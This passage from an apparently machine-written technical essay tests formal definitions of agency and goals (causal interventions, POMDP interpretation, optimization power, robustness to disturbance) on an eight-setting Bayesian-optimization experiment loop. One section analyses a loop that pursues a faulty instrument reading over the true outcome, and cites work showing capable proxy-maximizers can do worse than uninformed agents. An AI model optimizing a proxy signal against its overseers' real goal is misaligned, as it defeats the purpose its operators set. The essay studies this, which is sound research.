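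Both responses are reasonable, because the surrogate model starts by expecting an outcome of about 0, give or take 1. A reading of −1 therefore suggests that settings near 1 are poor, and a reading of 2 suggests that setting 1 is unusually good. When the loop chooses its second query, it has only one reading, which isn't enough to show that the surface is flat. The mouse in the corresponding experiment has had many rounds to learn that its choices don't matter.

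The failure lasts longer than the search on the original surface, where the loop settles at the third query. If every setting gives −1, none is good enough to stop the search, so the loop tries all eight and doesn't return to setting 1 until the ninth query. If every setting gives 2, it never leaves setting 1. The observer therefore gets "no agent" at every query from the second to the eighth and "agent" from the ninth onward.

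Laboratories stop long before the equivalent of the ninth query. The dye laboratory's 48 mixtures and the Liverpool laboratory's 688 experiments covered a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If their optimizers treated flat surfaces with low outcomes as the eight-setting loop does, they would still be exploring when the experiments ended, and the test would classify them as non-agents. A real optimizer might settle sooner, because it usually re-estimates the kernel as data come in. Some loops never settle because their programmers have forbidden repeats, so the observer would have to treat another variable as the decision, such as the setting the loop recommends at the end.

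Much of the problem goes away if the loop subtracts the average of its readings so far before it updates the surrogate model. All flat surfaces then give it the same data, because every adjusted reading is 0. Its second query is 8 on every surface, but its third is 7 on the original surface, 2 on the reversed one and 4 on every flat one. The loop therefore meets both conditions while it is still exploring. The subtraction only stops the loop from treating the overall level of the readings as evidence about particular settings, and doesn't give it a new goal.

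The causal test usually attributes a goal more readily to a loop that repeats the same experiment than to one that is still searching, because it identifies goals by where a system ends up after learning. Most descriptions of purposeful behavior would fit the searching loop better. In a campaign of only a few dozen experiments, a negative result may mean only that the loop hasn't had time to learn that its choices have no effect.

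### The reading or the true outcome?

On the surfaces used so far, the reading equals the true outcome, so the test can't show which one the loop pursues. Suppose instead that the instrument reads 3 too high at setting 8, perhaps because something in that mixture interferes with the sensor. The chemistry is unchanged. The loop starts at setting 1 and reads −1, then goes to setting 8 and reads 3. The next-highest score is 2.35 at setting 7, so the loop stays at 8. Its queries are 1, 8, 8, 8 and so on, even though the true outcome at setting 8 is 0.

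The graph now needs three object-level variables: the query, the true outcome and the reading. The query affects the true outcome, which affects the reading. The query also affects the reading directly, because the fault occurs at only one setting.

The observer can test the true outcome by reversing the response surface while the instrument works normally. The settled query moves from 6 to 3, so there is an arrow from the true outcome's mechanism to the decision rule. To check the own-sake condition, the observer then cuts the reading off from the true outcome, for example by making the instrument show 0 whatever happens. With the reading fixed, the loop ends at setting 1 whatever the response surface, so the arrow isn't terminal.

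The reading passes the causal test. Adding 3 to the reading at setting 8 moves the settled query from 6 to 8 while the true outcomes stay the same. The reading affects nothing further in the folded graph. When the observer cuts the query's effect on both the outcome and the reading, the loop ends at setting 1 whichever constant the instrument shows. The arrow from the reading's mechanism is therefore terminal.

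Algorithm 2 labels the reading as the utility and the true outcome as chance. The true outcome matters to the loop only through its effect on the reading, just as position matters to the mouse on the ice only through its effect on another variable. If the observer had left the reading out of the graph, the algorithm would have labeled the true outcome as the utility instead.

One could still say that the loop wants a high true outcome and has a false belief about setting 8. A chemist with the same false belief might well keep returning to setting 8 too. But Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people when the consequences of their actions change. Once told about the fault, a chemist who wanted the true outcome would leave setting 8. The loop cannot be told, because the instrument is its only source of information. Saying that it wants the true outcome therefore does not predict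 anything it could do.

A laboratory can still catch faulty readings with checks outside the loop. For example, the Liverpool team's later check of its best mixture could have exposed an error in the original reading. But the check came after the search and had no effect on the loop's queries, so including it would not change the label.

### What the test costs

Each mechanism intervention requires a new campaign. The outcomes in the eight-setting example take six values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. If the observer restricts the surfaces to these values, reaching a verdict on the settled loop takes eight campaigns, two for the own-sake condition and one for each of the six constants. The eight campaigns would take about 32 hours in the dye laboratory, at about four hours each, and 64 days in the Liverpool laboratory, at eight days each.

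These are minimum figures. The dye laboratory's optimizer starts with 12 random mixtures, so two campaigns on the same surface can end in different places. The observer would have to repeat each campaign enough times to distinguish a response from chance. Proving that an arrow is absent also takes much more testing than finding one. A single pair of surfaces can show that the loop responds, but Algorithm 1 would have to try all 6⁸ = 1,679,616 surfaces to show strictly that the jammed pump never does.

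Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software. An observer can test an experiment loop in software by disconnecting the optimizer from the robot. The flat surfaces need no chemistry, since the reading is the same whatever the robot mixes. The dye optimizer took 16 seconds on average to choose a mixture, so the 36 choices in a campaign would take under ten minutes, and six flat surfaces would take less than an hour. For surfaces that aren't flat, the observer could use a model fitted to real data. Burger and colleagues have run their optimizer a hundred times on such a model, though always on the same surface.

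Some mechanism interventions would also be easy in a physical laboratory. Someone could swap the bottles of red and blue dye before a campaign without changing the optimizer's settings. If the optimizer responds to the effects of its choices, it should end up choosing "blue" where it used to choose "red". Changing the target is a similar intervention because it changes the score that each mixture earns. The dye laboratory did this, and its optimizer matched two targets that required different mixtures. This is evidence that the optimizer responds to a change in consequences, although the no-effect condition would need a separate experiment.

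### Labels drawn by hand and a yes-or-no verdict

MacDermott and colleagues developed their score partly in response to this test. Their main objection is that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. They redraw the mouse example with the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The causal structure is essentially the same, but the algorithms find an agent only when the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms.

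The loop has the same problem. In the previous section's calculation with two surfaces, the response surface was an ordinary chance variable with an arrow to the query, and the settled loop received the maximum score. Algorithm 2 would find no agent in that diagram, because the diagram contains no mechanisms. The observer gets the verdict "agent" only by drawing the response surface as a mechanism.

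In a repeated process, it is natural to call something a mechanism if it stays the same from round to round for long enough that the system can learn about it, and an object-level variable if it can take a new value each round. On this basis the response surface is clearly a mechanism and each reading is clearly object-level. Other parts of a laboratory are harder to classify. If the lamp that drives a reaction dims over a campaign, its brightness is nearly constant from one experiment to the next but not from the first day to the last, so the modeller could label it either way. The objection is therefore weaker for a loop on a fixed surface than for systems in general, but it still applies.

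MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is binary. The loop with κ = 1 finds the best setting on both the original surface and its mirror image, while the loop with κ = 0 settles at an outcome of 0 on both. The two loops get the same label because each moves when the surface changes and neither responds to a flat surface once it has settled.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, keep the causal definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They divide what they call functional agency into three abilities, each with its own scale. A system can generate actions by reacting to the latest input, by keeping a summary of its situation, or by using flexible knowledge. Its model of outcomes can contain correlations, the effects of its own actions, or imagined alternatives to what happened. It can adapt to its context, update its parameters,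 or reflect and change strategy. They exclude thermostats, which react to temperature but have no model of outcomes and don't adapt.

On these scales, the eight-setting loop would keep a summary (the surrogate model), predict the effects of its actions and adapt to its context. A laboratory loop that re-estimates its kernel would also update its parameters. This places the loop well above the thermostat and close to the robotic gripper that Miehling and colleagues use as an example. But the scales still don't separate the loops with κ = 0 and κ = 1, because they have the same parts and differ only in how well they search.

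*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which adapting is not enough. An agent must respond rationally to its utility whatever the other mechanisms are. The usual standard of rationality is best response, which means choosing a policy that no other policy beats. If a utility never varies, all choices are equally good, so every variable meets this standard for that utility and even the jammed pump is trivially an agent. To exclude such cases, the paper calls an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

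The settled loop's policy differs between surfaces, since it queries 6 on one and 3 on another. But it isn't a best responder to the reading, because it stays at setting 6 when setting 5 would give a reading of 3. The definition of Jørgensen and colleagues allows other standards of rationality, so the observer could require only that the settled setting be no worse than the starting one. The loop meets that standard on every surface, because it always measures the starting setting and settles at the best one it has measured. The loop with κ = 0 meets it too. Both loops are therefore agents for the reading under the looser standard, though neither is under best response.

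MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might also improve their own score by distinguishing a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its past behavior, but they leave this to future work. The previous section's calculation with two surfaces is a small version of the idea. In that calculation, the score differs between the two loops that get the same result on the causal test, but it is higher for the pump stuck at setting 6 than for the loop with κ = 0, even though that loop responds to its readings.

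## Reading the loop as beliefs plus optimal choice

The causal test needs a new campaign for each change to the response surface, and it doesn't examine what happens inside the loop. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, and its outputs as the best choices given those beliefs and some goal. They acknowledge that knowing the inner workings is a strong assumption, but anyone with the code of an experiment loop can inspect its state. Their only worked example is a textbook decision problem, so the calculations for the loop are new.

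### Hidden states, beliefs and a map between them

A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world directly. It specifies the possible hidden states, actions and sensor values, and the probability of each next hidden state and sensor value after each action. It also specifies a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

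The standard solution works with a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, which Bayes' rule updates after each action and sensor value. The value of a belief satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = highest value, over all actions a, of [expected reward of a under b + γ × expected V(b′)]

Here b′ is the updated belief. The action that gives the highest value is the optimal one for that belief, written π*(b).

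Biehl and Virgo consider a machine with an internal state m that changes with each input and an output ω(m) that depends only on that state. The observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief to each internal state. The machine then has to meet two conditions:

- **Belief condition:** when an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief assigned to the old state.
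- **Optimality condition:** ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)) for every state m.

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The hidden states and rewards need no physical counterpart, and the machine never observes the rewards. In their example, the machine's state is one number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that a two-state world is in state 1. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. This is the known optimal policy for that problem.

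Biehl and Virgo check whether one description is consistent with the machine's dynamics, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare how well two descriptions predict behavior. Biehl and Virgo's observer therefore needs no list of devices, and the tie between the loop's program and its goal doesn't arise. McGregor and colleagues likewise treat mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behavior, not as competing hypotheses. But Biehl and Virgo's optimality condition covers every state the machine could be in, so the loop fails if it would make even one poor choice on a surface it never meets.

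In the eight-setting example, the hidden state is the response surface, which never changes. The query is the action, the reading is the sensor value, the data record is the machine's state, and the surrogate model supplies the beliefs. The observer still has to choose the reward.

### Does the surrogate model follow Bayes' rule?

A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and exact arithmetic meets the belief condition by construction. After the reading of −1 at setting 1, the model predicts −0.031 at setting 6 and −0.008 at setting 8. The reading of 0 at setting 8 is 0.008 higher than predicted, and Bayes' rule raises the mean at setting 6 by a quarter of that difference, to −0.029. Recomputing the model from both readings gives the same number. Biehl and Virgo restrict beliefs to finitely many possibilities, and a Gaussian process covers infinitely many, but *Interpreting Dynamical Systems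 as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) also defines the condition for continuous quantities.

Re-estimating the kernel breaks the condition. If the software raises the correlation between neighbours from 0.5 to 0.8 after the second reading, the predicted outcome at setting 2 falls from −0.50 to −0.78. Under the old beliefs, a reading six settings away should have left that prediction almost unchanged. A loop could avoid this by starting with a probability distribution over the correlation and updating it along with its other beliefs, but laboratories usually plug in a single best estimate. Approximate updating also fails, because Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian beliefs.

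The observer can avoid both problems. Because the loop keeps its whole record, he can ignore the surrogate model and assign each record the exact posterior from a prior he chooses. The belief condition then holds automatically. Any error in the surrogate model counts against the optimality condition instead, since the loop's queries may no longer be the best ones for the assigned beliefs.

A wrong noise model does less damage. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor require beliefs to be consistent with one another, not correct about the world. If the Liverpool laboratory's software had assumed two percent noise instead of the nine percent that Burger and colleagues measured, it would have been overconfident, but its beliefs would still have followed Bayes' rule. In the extreme case, the model assumes no noise at all. If setting 6 then gives 2.0 followed by 1.9, the second reading is impossible under the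 model, and the definition places no constraint on what the machine does next.

A system can also meet the belief condition trivially. The jammed pump meets it if the observer assumes a world with only one possible state, so that there is nothing to learn. If the reward is highest for setting 6, the pump meets the optimality condition too. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within a chosen range, although those beliefs may be trivial. Like Dennett, they treat the beliefs as part of a stance but the patterns behind them as real. McGregor and colleagues do not yet have a way to rank attributions, and suspect that limits on a system's memory and computation will provide one.

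### One experiment left

A natural goal for a campaign is the best outcome found by the end. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (2020) sets this out as a sequential problem. Let v₁(x) be the expected improvement from querying x when one experiment remains. With k experiments left, the value of querying x is

vₖ(x) = v₁(x) + expected value of [highest vₖ₋₁(x′) after the reading at x]

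The recursion works because the total improvement is the sum of the improvements at each step. If the best reading so far is 1 and the next two are 1.5 and 2, the total improvement is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) uses this identity to derive the two-step case.

With one experiment left, the choice affects no later query. The average gain in the final result is then exactly the expected improvement, so maximizing expected improvement is optimal. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) describes this strategy as optimal for someone who always assumes they will stop after the next observation.

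A loop that uses expected improvement can therefore meet both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions if the observer includes the best reading so far in the state, makes each improvement the reward and sets γ to 0. The loop is then an agent whose goal is to maximize the expected improvement from the next experiment alone.

The upper confidence bound is harder to fit because an expected reward is an average over hidden states, weighted by their probabilities, and a standard deviation isn't. Letting the reward depend on the record would accommodate the bound, but the observer could then justify any program by rewarding whatever it does. It is more informative to ask whether some simple goal about outcomes makes the loop's queries optimal.

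### What could the eight-setting loop be maximizing?

With one experiment left, the two obvious goals are to maximize the best outcome found or to maximize the total of all outcomes. Maximizing the expected total means testing the setting with the highest predicted mean.

| Query | The loop's choice | Best outcome found, one experiment left | Total outcome, one experiment left | Total outcome, campaign ends after the fourth query |
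|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Expected improvement matches the loop on the third query but picks setting 5 on the fourth, where the loop repeats setting 6. The total-outcome goal explains that repeat but would have kept the loop at setting 8 on the third query, as happens with κ = 0.

Planning further ahead doesn't make the loop's choices fit the first goal, because a repeat without noise never adds to the best outcome found, while an untried setting might. Under the total-outcome goal, the third query has two experiments left, so the final query can repeat a good result. The value of the third query is then its predicted mean plus its expected improvement, which is 0.342 for setting 6, 0.328 for setting 7, 0.304 for setting 5 and 0 for setting 8. For the second query, with three experiments left, a rough numerical integration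 gives about 0.80 for setting 8 and no more than about 0.75 for any other. The loop's first four queries are therefore the ones an agent with the surrogate model's beliefs would choose to maximize the total outcome of a four-experiment campaign.

Whether the loop's choices match optimal ones depends on the length of the campaign. At the fourth query, trying setting 5 instead of repeating setting 6 lowers that experiment's expected result by 1.05. If 12 or fewer experiments remain, including that one, repeating setting 6 is optimal, since even full knowledge of the untried settings would recover at most 1.02 on average. With 24 or more left, trying setting 5 once and then keeping the better of the two has a higher expected total than repeating setting 6.

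An observer can check other lookahead lengths by working backwards through the recursion, but the calculation grows quickly. If the observer rounds each reading to one of 20 values, looking ahead three queries requires evaluating (8 × 20)³, or about four million, sequences, and looking ahead five requires about 100 billion.

### A patient loop

The loop's program has no end date, so an endless campaign with a discount factor γ fits it more naturally than a four-experiment one. The γ that would make the loop's choices optimal can be found from a record in which only one setting is untried, with predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the best reading so far is m. Trying that setting yields m − μ less on average than repeating the best one, but improves every later query by the expected improvement. The later queries together count for γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the current one. The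 loop with κ = 1 is indifferent when m − μ = σ, where the expected improvement is 0.0833σ. An optimal agent is indifferent at the same point only if γ/(1 − γ) = 12, or γ ≈ 0.923.

*The Gittins Index* (2025) presents an index for choosing among several uncertain processes by scoring each one separately. If the processes are independent and rewards are discounted, always choosing the highest score is optimal. For a noise-free setting, the index is μ + κσ, the same as the loop's own score. The value κ = 0 corresponds to γ = 0, κ = 1 to γ = 0.923 and κ = 2 to γ = 0.996. A loop with uncorrelated settings would therefore meet both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions. On the original surface, it would query settings 1 to 5 in order and stay at 5, because the reading of 1 there ties with the score of every untried setting. It would never find the reading of 2 at setting 6, but its choices would still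 be optimal given its beliefs.

No discount factor makes the eight-setting loop, whose settings are correlated, optimal for total outcome at every record, given the surrogate model's beliefs. Suppose that setting 1 reads 0.74 and settings 2 and 8 each read −1. The loop would query those three settings in that order and then return to setting 1 forever, because the best untried score is 0.738, at setting 5. With γ = 0.923, trying setting 5 once and then repeating the better setting is worth only about 0.005 less than staying at setting 1. But a reading at setting 5 also gives information about settings 4 and 6. If it were 0.74, the score for setting 6 would rise from 0.659 to 1.007, making that setting well worth trying. This possibility is worth much more than 0.005, so an optimal agent would try setting 5.

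The loop's score for a setting includes the uncertainty at that setting but not what a reading there would reveal about neighbouring settings. The loop's constant κ is also a problem when the budget is fixed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that the Gittins index for a fixed number of rounds depends on how many remain.

### Do laboratories need to look further ahead?

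Most laboratory loops would fail the optimality condition for any goal that spans a whole campaign, because they use one-step rules. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, says that looking further ahead is often intractable, even for two steps, but may be useful when the budget is very small. According to *Position* (2025), current methods can't feasibly approximate the optimal query more than a few steps before the end.

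Experiments with look-ahead have had mixed results. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) tested a two-step version of expected improvement on a three-dimensional grid, with 50,000 simulated campaigns for each number of initial experiments. Looking ahead made the total number of experiments depend less on the number of initial ones, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021) illustrates a case where a one-step rule that divides expected improvement by cost spends its budget on low-cost, unpromising points, while a look-ahead rule finds a point near the optimum in two evaluations.

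*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found no such benefit on Ackley, a standard test function with many local optima. After 100 iterations in ten dimensions, the best value averaged −19.69 for two-step expected improvement and −19.29 for a logarithmic one-step version (higher is better). For the knowledge gradient, which values a query by how much it should raise the best predicted outcome, the averages were −7.61 with two steps and −5.74 with one. Each average comes from only ten trials.

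In a few special problems, researchers can compute the optimal policy and compare other policies with it. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) reports that the knowledge gradient reached 98 percent of optimal performance in one set of these problems. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, a policy that is 98 percent optimal fails just as a random one does. For laboratory loops, a test that measured how far a policy falls short of optimal would be more informative.

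### Curiosity as a goal in itself

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses it to choose experiments, writes the quantity as

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log p*(y))

where p*(y) is a probability distribution that gives preferred outcomes higher probability. The paper notes that the second part is an ordinary expected utility, with log p*(y) as the reward. The first part is what separates the theory from a POMDP. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), active inference makes information gain an objective in its own right. In a POMDP, information is valuable only if it leads to higher rewards later. Information gain also isn't an average of fixed rewards over hidden states, so a loop that maximizes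 it needn't meet the optimality condition.

In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues rewrite several standard acquisition rules in this form. For expected improvement, the reward is the improvement and there is no information term. The rewritten rule chooses the same query as the original for every record, so any test that depends only on the loop's behavior must give the same result for both.

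The match with the upper confidence bound is only approximate, because the information term corresponds to a variance and the original rule uses a standard deviation. This difference can change the queries. If the score in the eight-setting example becomes the mean plus the variance, the third query is setting 5, which scores 0.919 against 0.907 for setting 6. The full sequence of queries is then 1, 8, 5 and 6, and the loop settles at 6 one experiment later than with the original rule. *BOBA* (2026) goes further and replaces the upper confidence bound with an active-inference rule, as a proof of concept for problems in which the response surface shifts over time.

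Active inference can also plan several steps ahead, by tree search or dynamic programming, but Li and colleagues leave extending their own rule this way to future work. A one-step rule with an information term can make the same choices as a rule that plans further ahead. For uncorrelated, noise-free settings, an observer could describe the loop with κ = 1 as wanting information for its own sake, or as wanting only good outcomes and discounting each later experiment by 7.7 percent. Both descriptions predict the same query for every record, so no experiment on that loop could distinguish them.

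## Optimization power and resistance to disturbance

Biehl and Virgo's test gives only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a graded measure that requires no assumptions about a system's beliefs. It is based on how unlikely it is that a random choice would do as well as the system did. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), looks at whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance. Neither post discusses Bayesian optimization, so the figures for the loop are new calculations.

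### Three bits in three experiments

To use Yudkowsky's measure, an observer ranks the possible outcomes by preference and counts how many are at least as good as the one the system reached. Then

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In his post *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a process with 20 bits of power, which can hit a target that is one in a million.

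The settled loop stays at setting 6, the best of the eight, so its optimization power is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Ending at setting 5 or 7 would give 1.415 bits, because three of the eight settings do at least that well. Setting 4 would give 1 bit, setting 3 or 8 would give 0.415 bits, setting 2 would give 0.193 bits, and setting 1 would give 0 bits.

The formula compares the loop with a single random choice, although the loop had three tries. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the formula ignores the number of trials. A fairer baseline is to pick three different settings at random and keep the best. There are 56 possible sets of three.

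| Best outcome among the three | Number of combinations | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 1 | 25 | 1.415 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.415 |

average = (21 × 3 + 25 × 1.415 + 6 × 1 + 4 × 0.415) / 56 = 1.89 bits

The loop does 1.1 bits better than three random settings on this surface because the readings guide its queries. The gain depends on neighbouring settings having similar outcomes, as the surrogate model assumes. If the eight outcomes were shuffled at random among the settings, any rule that made three different queries would average 1.89 bits. The gain can also vanish on a similar surface. If setting 5's outcome is changed to 3, the loop settles at the second-best setting and scores 2 bits, while three random settings average 2.05.

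The 3 bits are also weak evidence that anything is optimizing. Random choice finds setting 6 in 21 of the 56 combinations, so finding it would favor even an optimizer certain to succeed over random choice by only 8 to 3.

### Dividing by the resources used

An exhaustive search of the eight settings always scores 3 bits, and a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that such a search would usually score best if the measure ignored the resources used. Yudkowsky answers in the same post by calling this quantity power and reserving "intelligence" for power divided by the resources used. In a post published the day after *Measuring Optimization Power* and summarized in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he also allows dividing by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system.

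The loop gains 3 bits in three experiments, or 1 bit per experiment. A single random experiment is almost as efficient, averaging 0.98 bits. The loop with κ = 2 runs six different experiments before it settles at setting 6, so it gains half a bit per experiment. By this ratio, one random experiment is better than a search that finds the best setting. The ratio favors stopping early because the first bit is much easier to get than the third.

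A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* argues that the original measure already includes costs, since a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. This is true if the observer fixes a budget beforehand. The table shows the optimization power, in bits, of the best setting found within each budget.

| Experiments allowed | Loop with κ = 1 | Loop with κ = 2 | Different random settings (average) |
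|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.42 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.17 |

Both loops start at the worst setting, so random choice does better for the first two experiments. With a budget of three experiments, random choice still beats the loop with κ = 2. A chemist with a fixed number of samples would learn more from this table than from the ratio.

Some recent proposals measure intelligence or control relative to energy use. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) surveys several, including one by Perrier that relates power consumption to a behavioral score for intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures control per joule using empowerment, which reflects how many distinct states a system can reliably bring about. With N equally available states, empowerment is log₂ N bits. The eight settings produce six different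 readings, so a working loop has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of one-step empowerment over its readings, and a loop with a jammed pump has none. The loops with κ = 0 and κ = 1 have the same empowerment because they control the same equipment. As *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out, empowerment is not tied to any reward, so it can show that a loop is able to steer but not whether it steers toward good outcomes.

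### What the observer has to supply

The score of 3 bits depends on the observer's ranking. If the chemist wanted an outcome as close to 1 as possible, six of the eight settings would be at least as good as setting 6, and the same queries would score 0.415 bits. The score uses only the order of the settings, so the loop would still score 3 bits whether setting 6 beat the next-best setting by 1 or by 0.001. The size of that difference does affect the maximum-entropy score for any loop that sometimes chooses other settings.

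The choice of ranking matters most when the reading and the true outcome differ. With the instrument that reads 3 too high at setting 8, the loop settles on that setting and gets the highest reading. It scores 3 bits if the observer ranks settings by reading, but 0.415 bits if the observer ranks them by true outcome.

Two papers study what happens when a system optimizes the wrong quantity, and both treat optimization power as an adjustable parameter instead of measuring it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a "Boltzmann optimizer" that behaves much like the maximum-entropy policy, with power in the role of β, except that at zero power it keeps a given baseline probability for each state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect stand-in for the true goal can do worse than an uninformed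 agent, while a suitably constrained agent can do better.

With the faulty instrument, more optimization power helps the chemist only up to a point. Suppose a Boltzmann optimizer starts with all eight settings equally likely and multiplies each probability by exp(power × reading). At zero power, the true outcome averages 0.375. It rises to about 0.60 at a power of 0.66, because moderate optimization favors settings 5, 6 and 7 as well as 8. At higher powers it falls toward 0 as the optimizer concentrates on the faulty setting.

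The observer also chooses the reference set. Counting the six distinct outcomes instead of the eight settings reduces the score from 3 bits to 2.58. In the Liverpool search, the maximum score would be 23.2 bits with five possible amounts of each ingredient and 33.2 with ten, so part of the score depends on how the observer drew up the list.

Equal weighting is also a choice, since Yudkowsky describes the measure as the probability that outcomes would have with no optimizer present, which needn't be uniform. If a competent chemist working without the loop would have picked setting 6 half the time, the loop's reaching it counts as only 1 bit of optimization. Yudkowsky thinks people judge impressiveness similarly, by discounting solutions that seem obvious to them.

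He accepts that exact values can't be obtained for most real problems. A laboratory could estimate the share of good mixtures by testing random ones, but confirming a one-in-a-million result would take about a million tests. The dye laboratory's robot takes four and a half minutes per test, so it would need more than eight years.

### Reversing the surface under a settled loop

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the final outcome, so a pump jammed at setting 6 also scores 3 bits. Flint's definition excludes the jammed pump. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites the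 guess while it is running. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

The loop's target can be any configuration in which it queries the best setting. On the original surface, the loop reaches the target from all eight starting settings. Suppose someone disturbs the loop by reversing the surface after it has settled at 6. The noise-free model can't fit two different readings for the same setting, so assume that each new reading overwrites the old one.

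| Query after the reversal | Setting | Reading | Highest scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 0.844 at setting 4, 0.818 at setting 5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1.175 at setting 5, 1.131 at setting 3 |
| Third | 5 | 0.5 | 1.131 at setting 3, 1 at setting 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 2 at setting 3, 1.175 at setting 2 |

The loop settles at setting 3, which is now the best, even though its record still contains outdated readings for settings 1 and 8. A frozen loop and the jammed pump both stay at 6, and their score falls from 3 bits to 0.415 bits. The disturbance therefore distinguishes systems that had identical records, just as the causal test identifies accidental optima.

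If the surface flips back to the original, the best setting is 6 again, but the loop queries 3, 4 and 7 and settles at 7, where the outcome is 1. It doesn't return to 6 because the record contains a reading of 0 there from the first reversal, and the model has no uncertainty about that reading. If the surrogate model's uncertainty about old readings grew over time, the loop would eventually check setting 6 again.

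Recovery also depends on how the loop combines old and new readings. Suppose it averaged them and had recorded 2 at setting 6 a hundred times. After the first reversal, it would need 23 readings of 0 before it tried another setting. A longer period of success would make it slower to respond to a change.

Flint also considers disturbances to the machinery. Changing one number in the loop's record can do permanent damage. If someone replaces the stored reading of 2 at setting 6 with −1, the loop queries 3, 4 and 5 and then stays at 5. It never returns to setting 6, so it never corrects the false reading.

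Flint calls a system dualistic if an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on, and retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target. The loop has both properties. The computer is separate from the mixture, and reversing one sign in the program makes the loop seek lower numbers. It then queries 1, 2 and 3 and settles at 1, the worst setting. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but it isn't retargetable, because no microscopic change to the ball or valley will send it somewhere else.

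### Selection or control?

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), argues that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option at any time, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. *Control vs Selection* contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point and back until they found the target.

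The loop resembles a selection process because all eight settings are always available, testing one doesn't change the others, and the chemist can keep the best. It also resembles control because each test requires a physical experiment, and Demski writes that a search turns into control as evaluating an option takes more resources. Demski classes slot-machine problems as control, even though the machines never change, because the player actually receives each reward.

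An experiment loop runs two searches. In the computer, the acquisition rule uses the surrogate model to compare candidates, which is selection and takes very little computation. In the laboratory, the loop has to choose a few experiments carefully, which is control. Demski describes this arrangement without naming Bayesian optimization, noting that if evaluations are resource-intensive enough, a search may build a model of the landscape and plan the most informative test points.

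Describing the loop as selection or as control gives very different numbers of bits. In queries 2 to 6, the loop tries settings 8, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Selection counts only the best outcome, and almost half of all possible sequences include setting 6, so the loop scores about 1.0 bit. It scores 9.0 bits as control, which counts the total outcome, because its total is 8 and only 66 of the 32,768 sequences do as well or better. The control description suits the upper confidence bound, which repeats setting 6, while selection suits expected improvement, which moves on to new settings.

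Demski also points out that the baseline for control is more subjective. A chemist can run random settings for comparison, but a controller takes only one path, so the observer has to imagine the others.

### Bottle caps, balls and evolution

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, which is a tiny region compared with all the places the water could be. So the cap would score many bits of optimization power if the observer ranked "water inside" highest. Daniel Filan used this example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) to argue against definitions that count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be with the system absent or scrambled.

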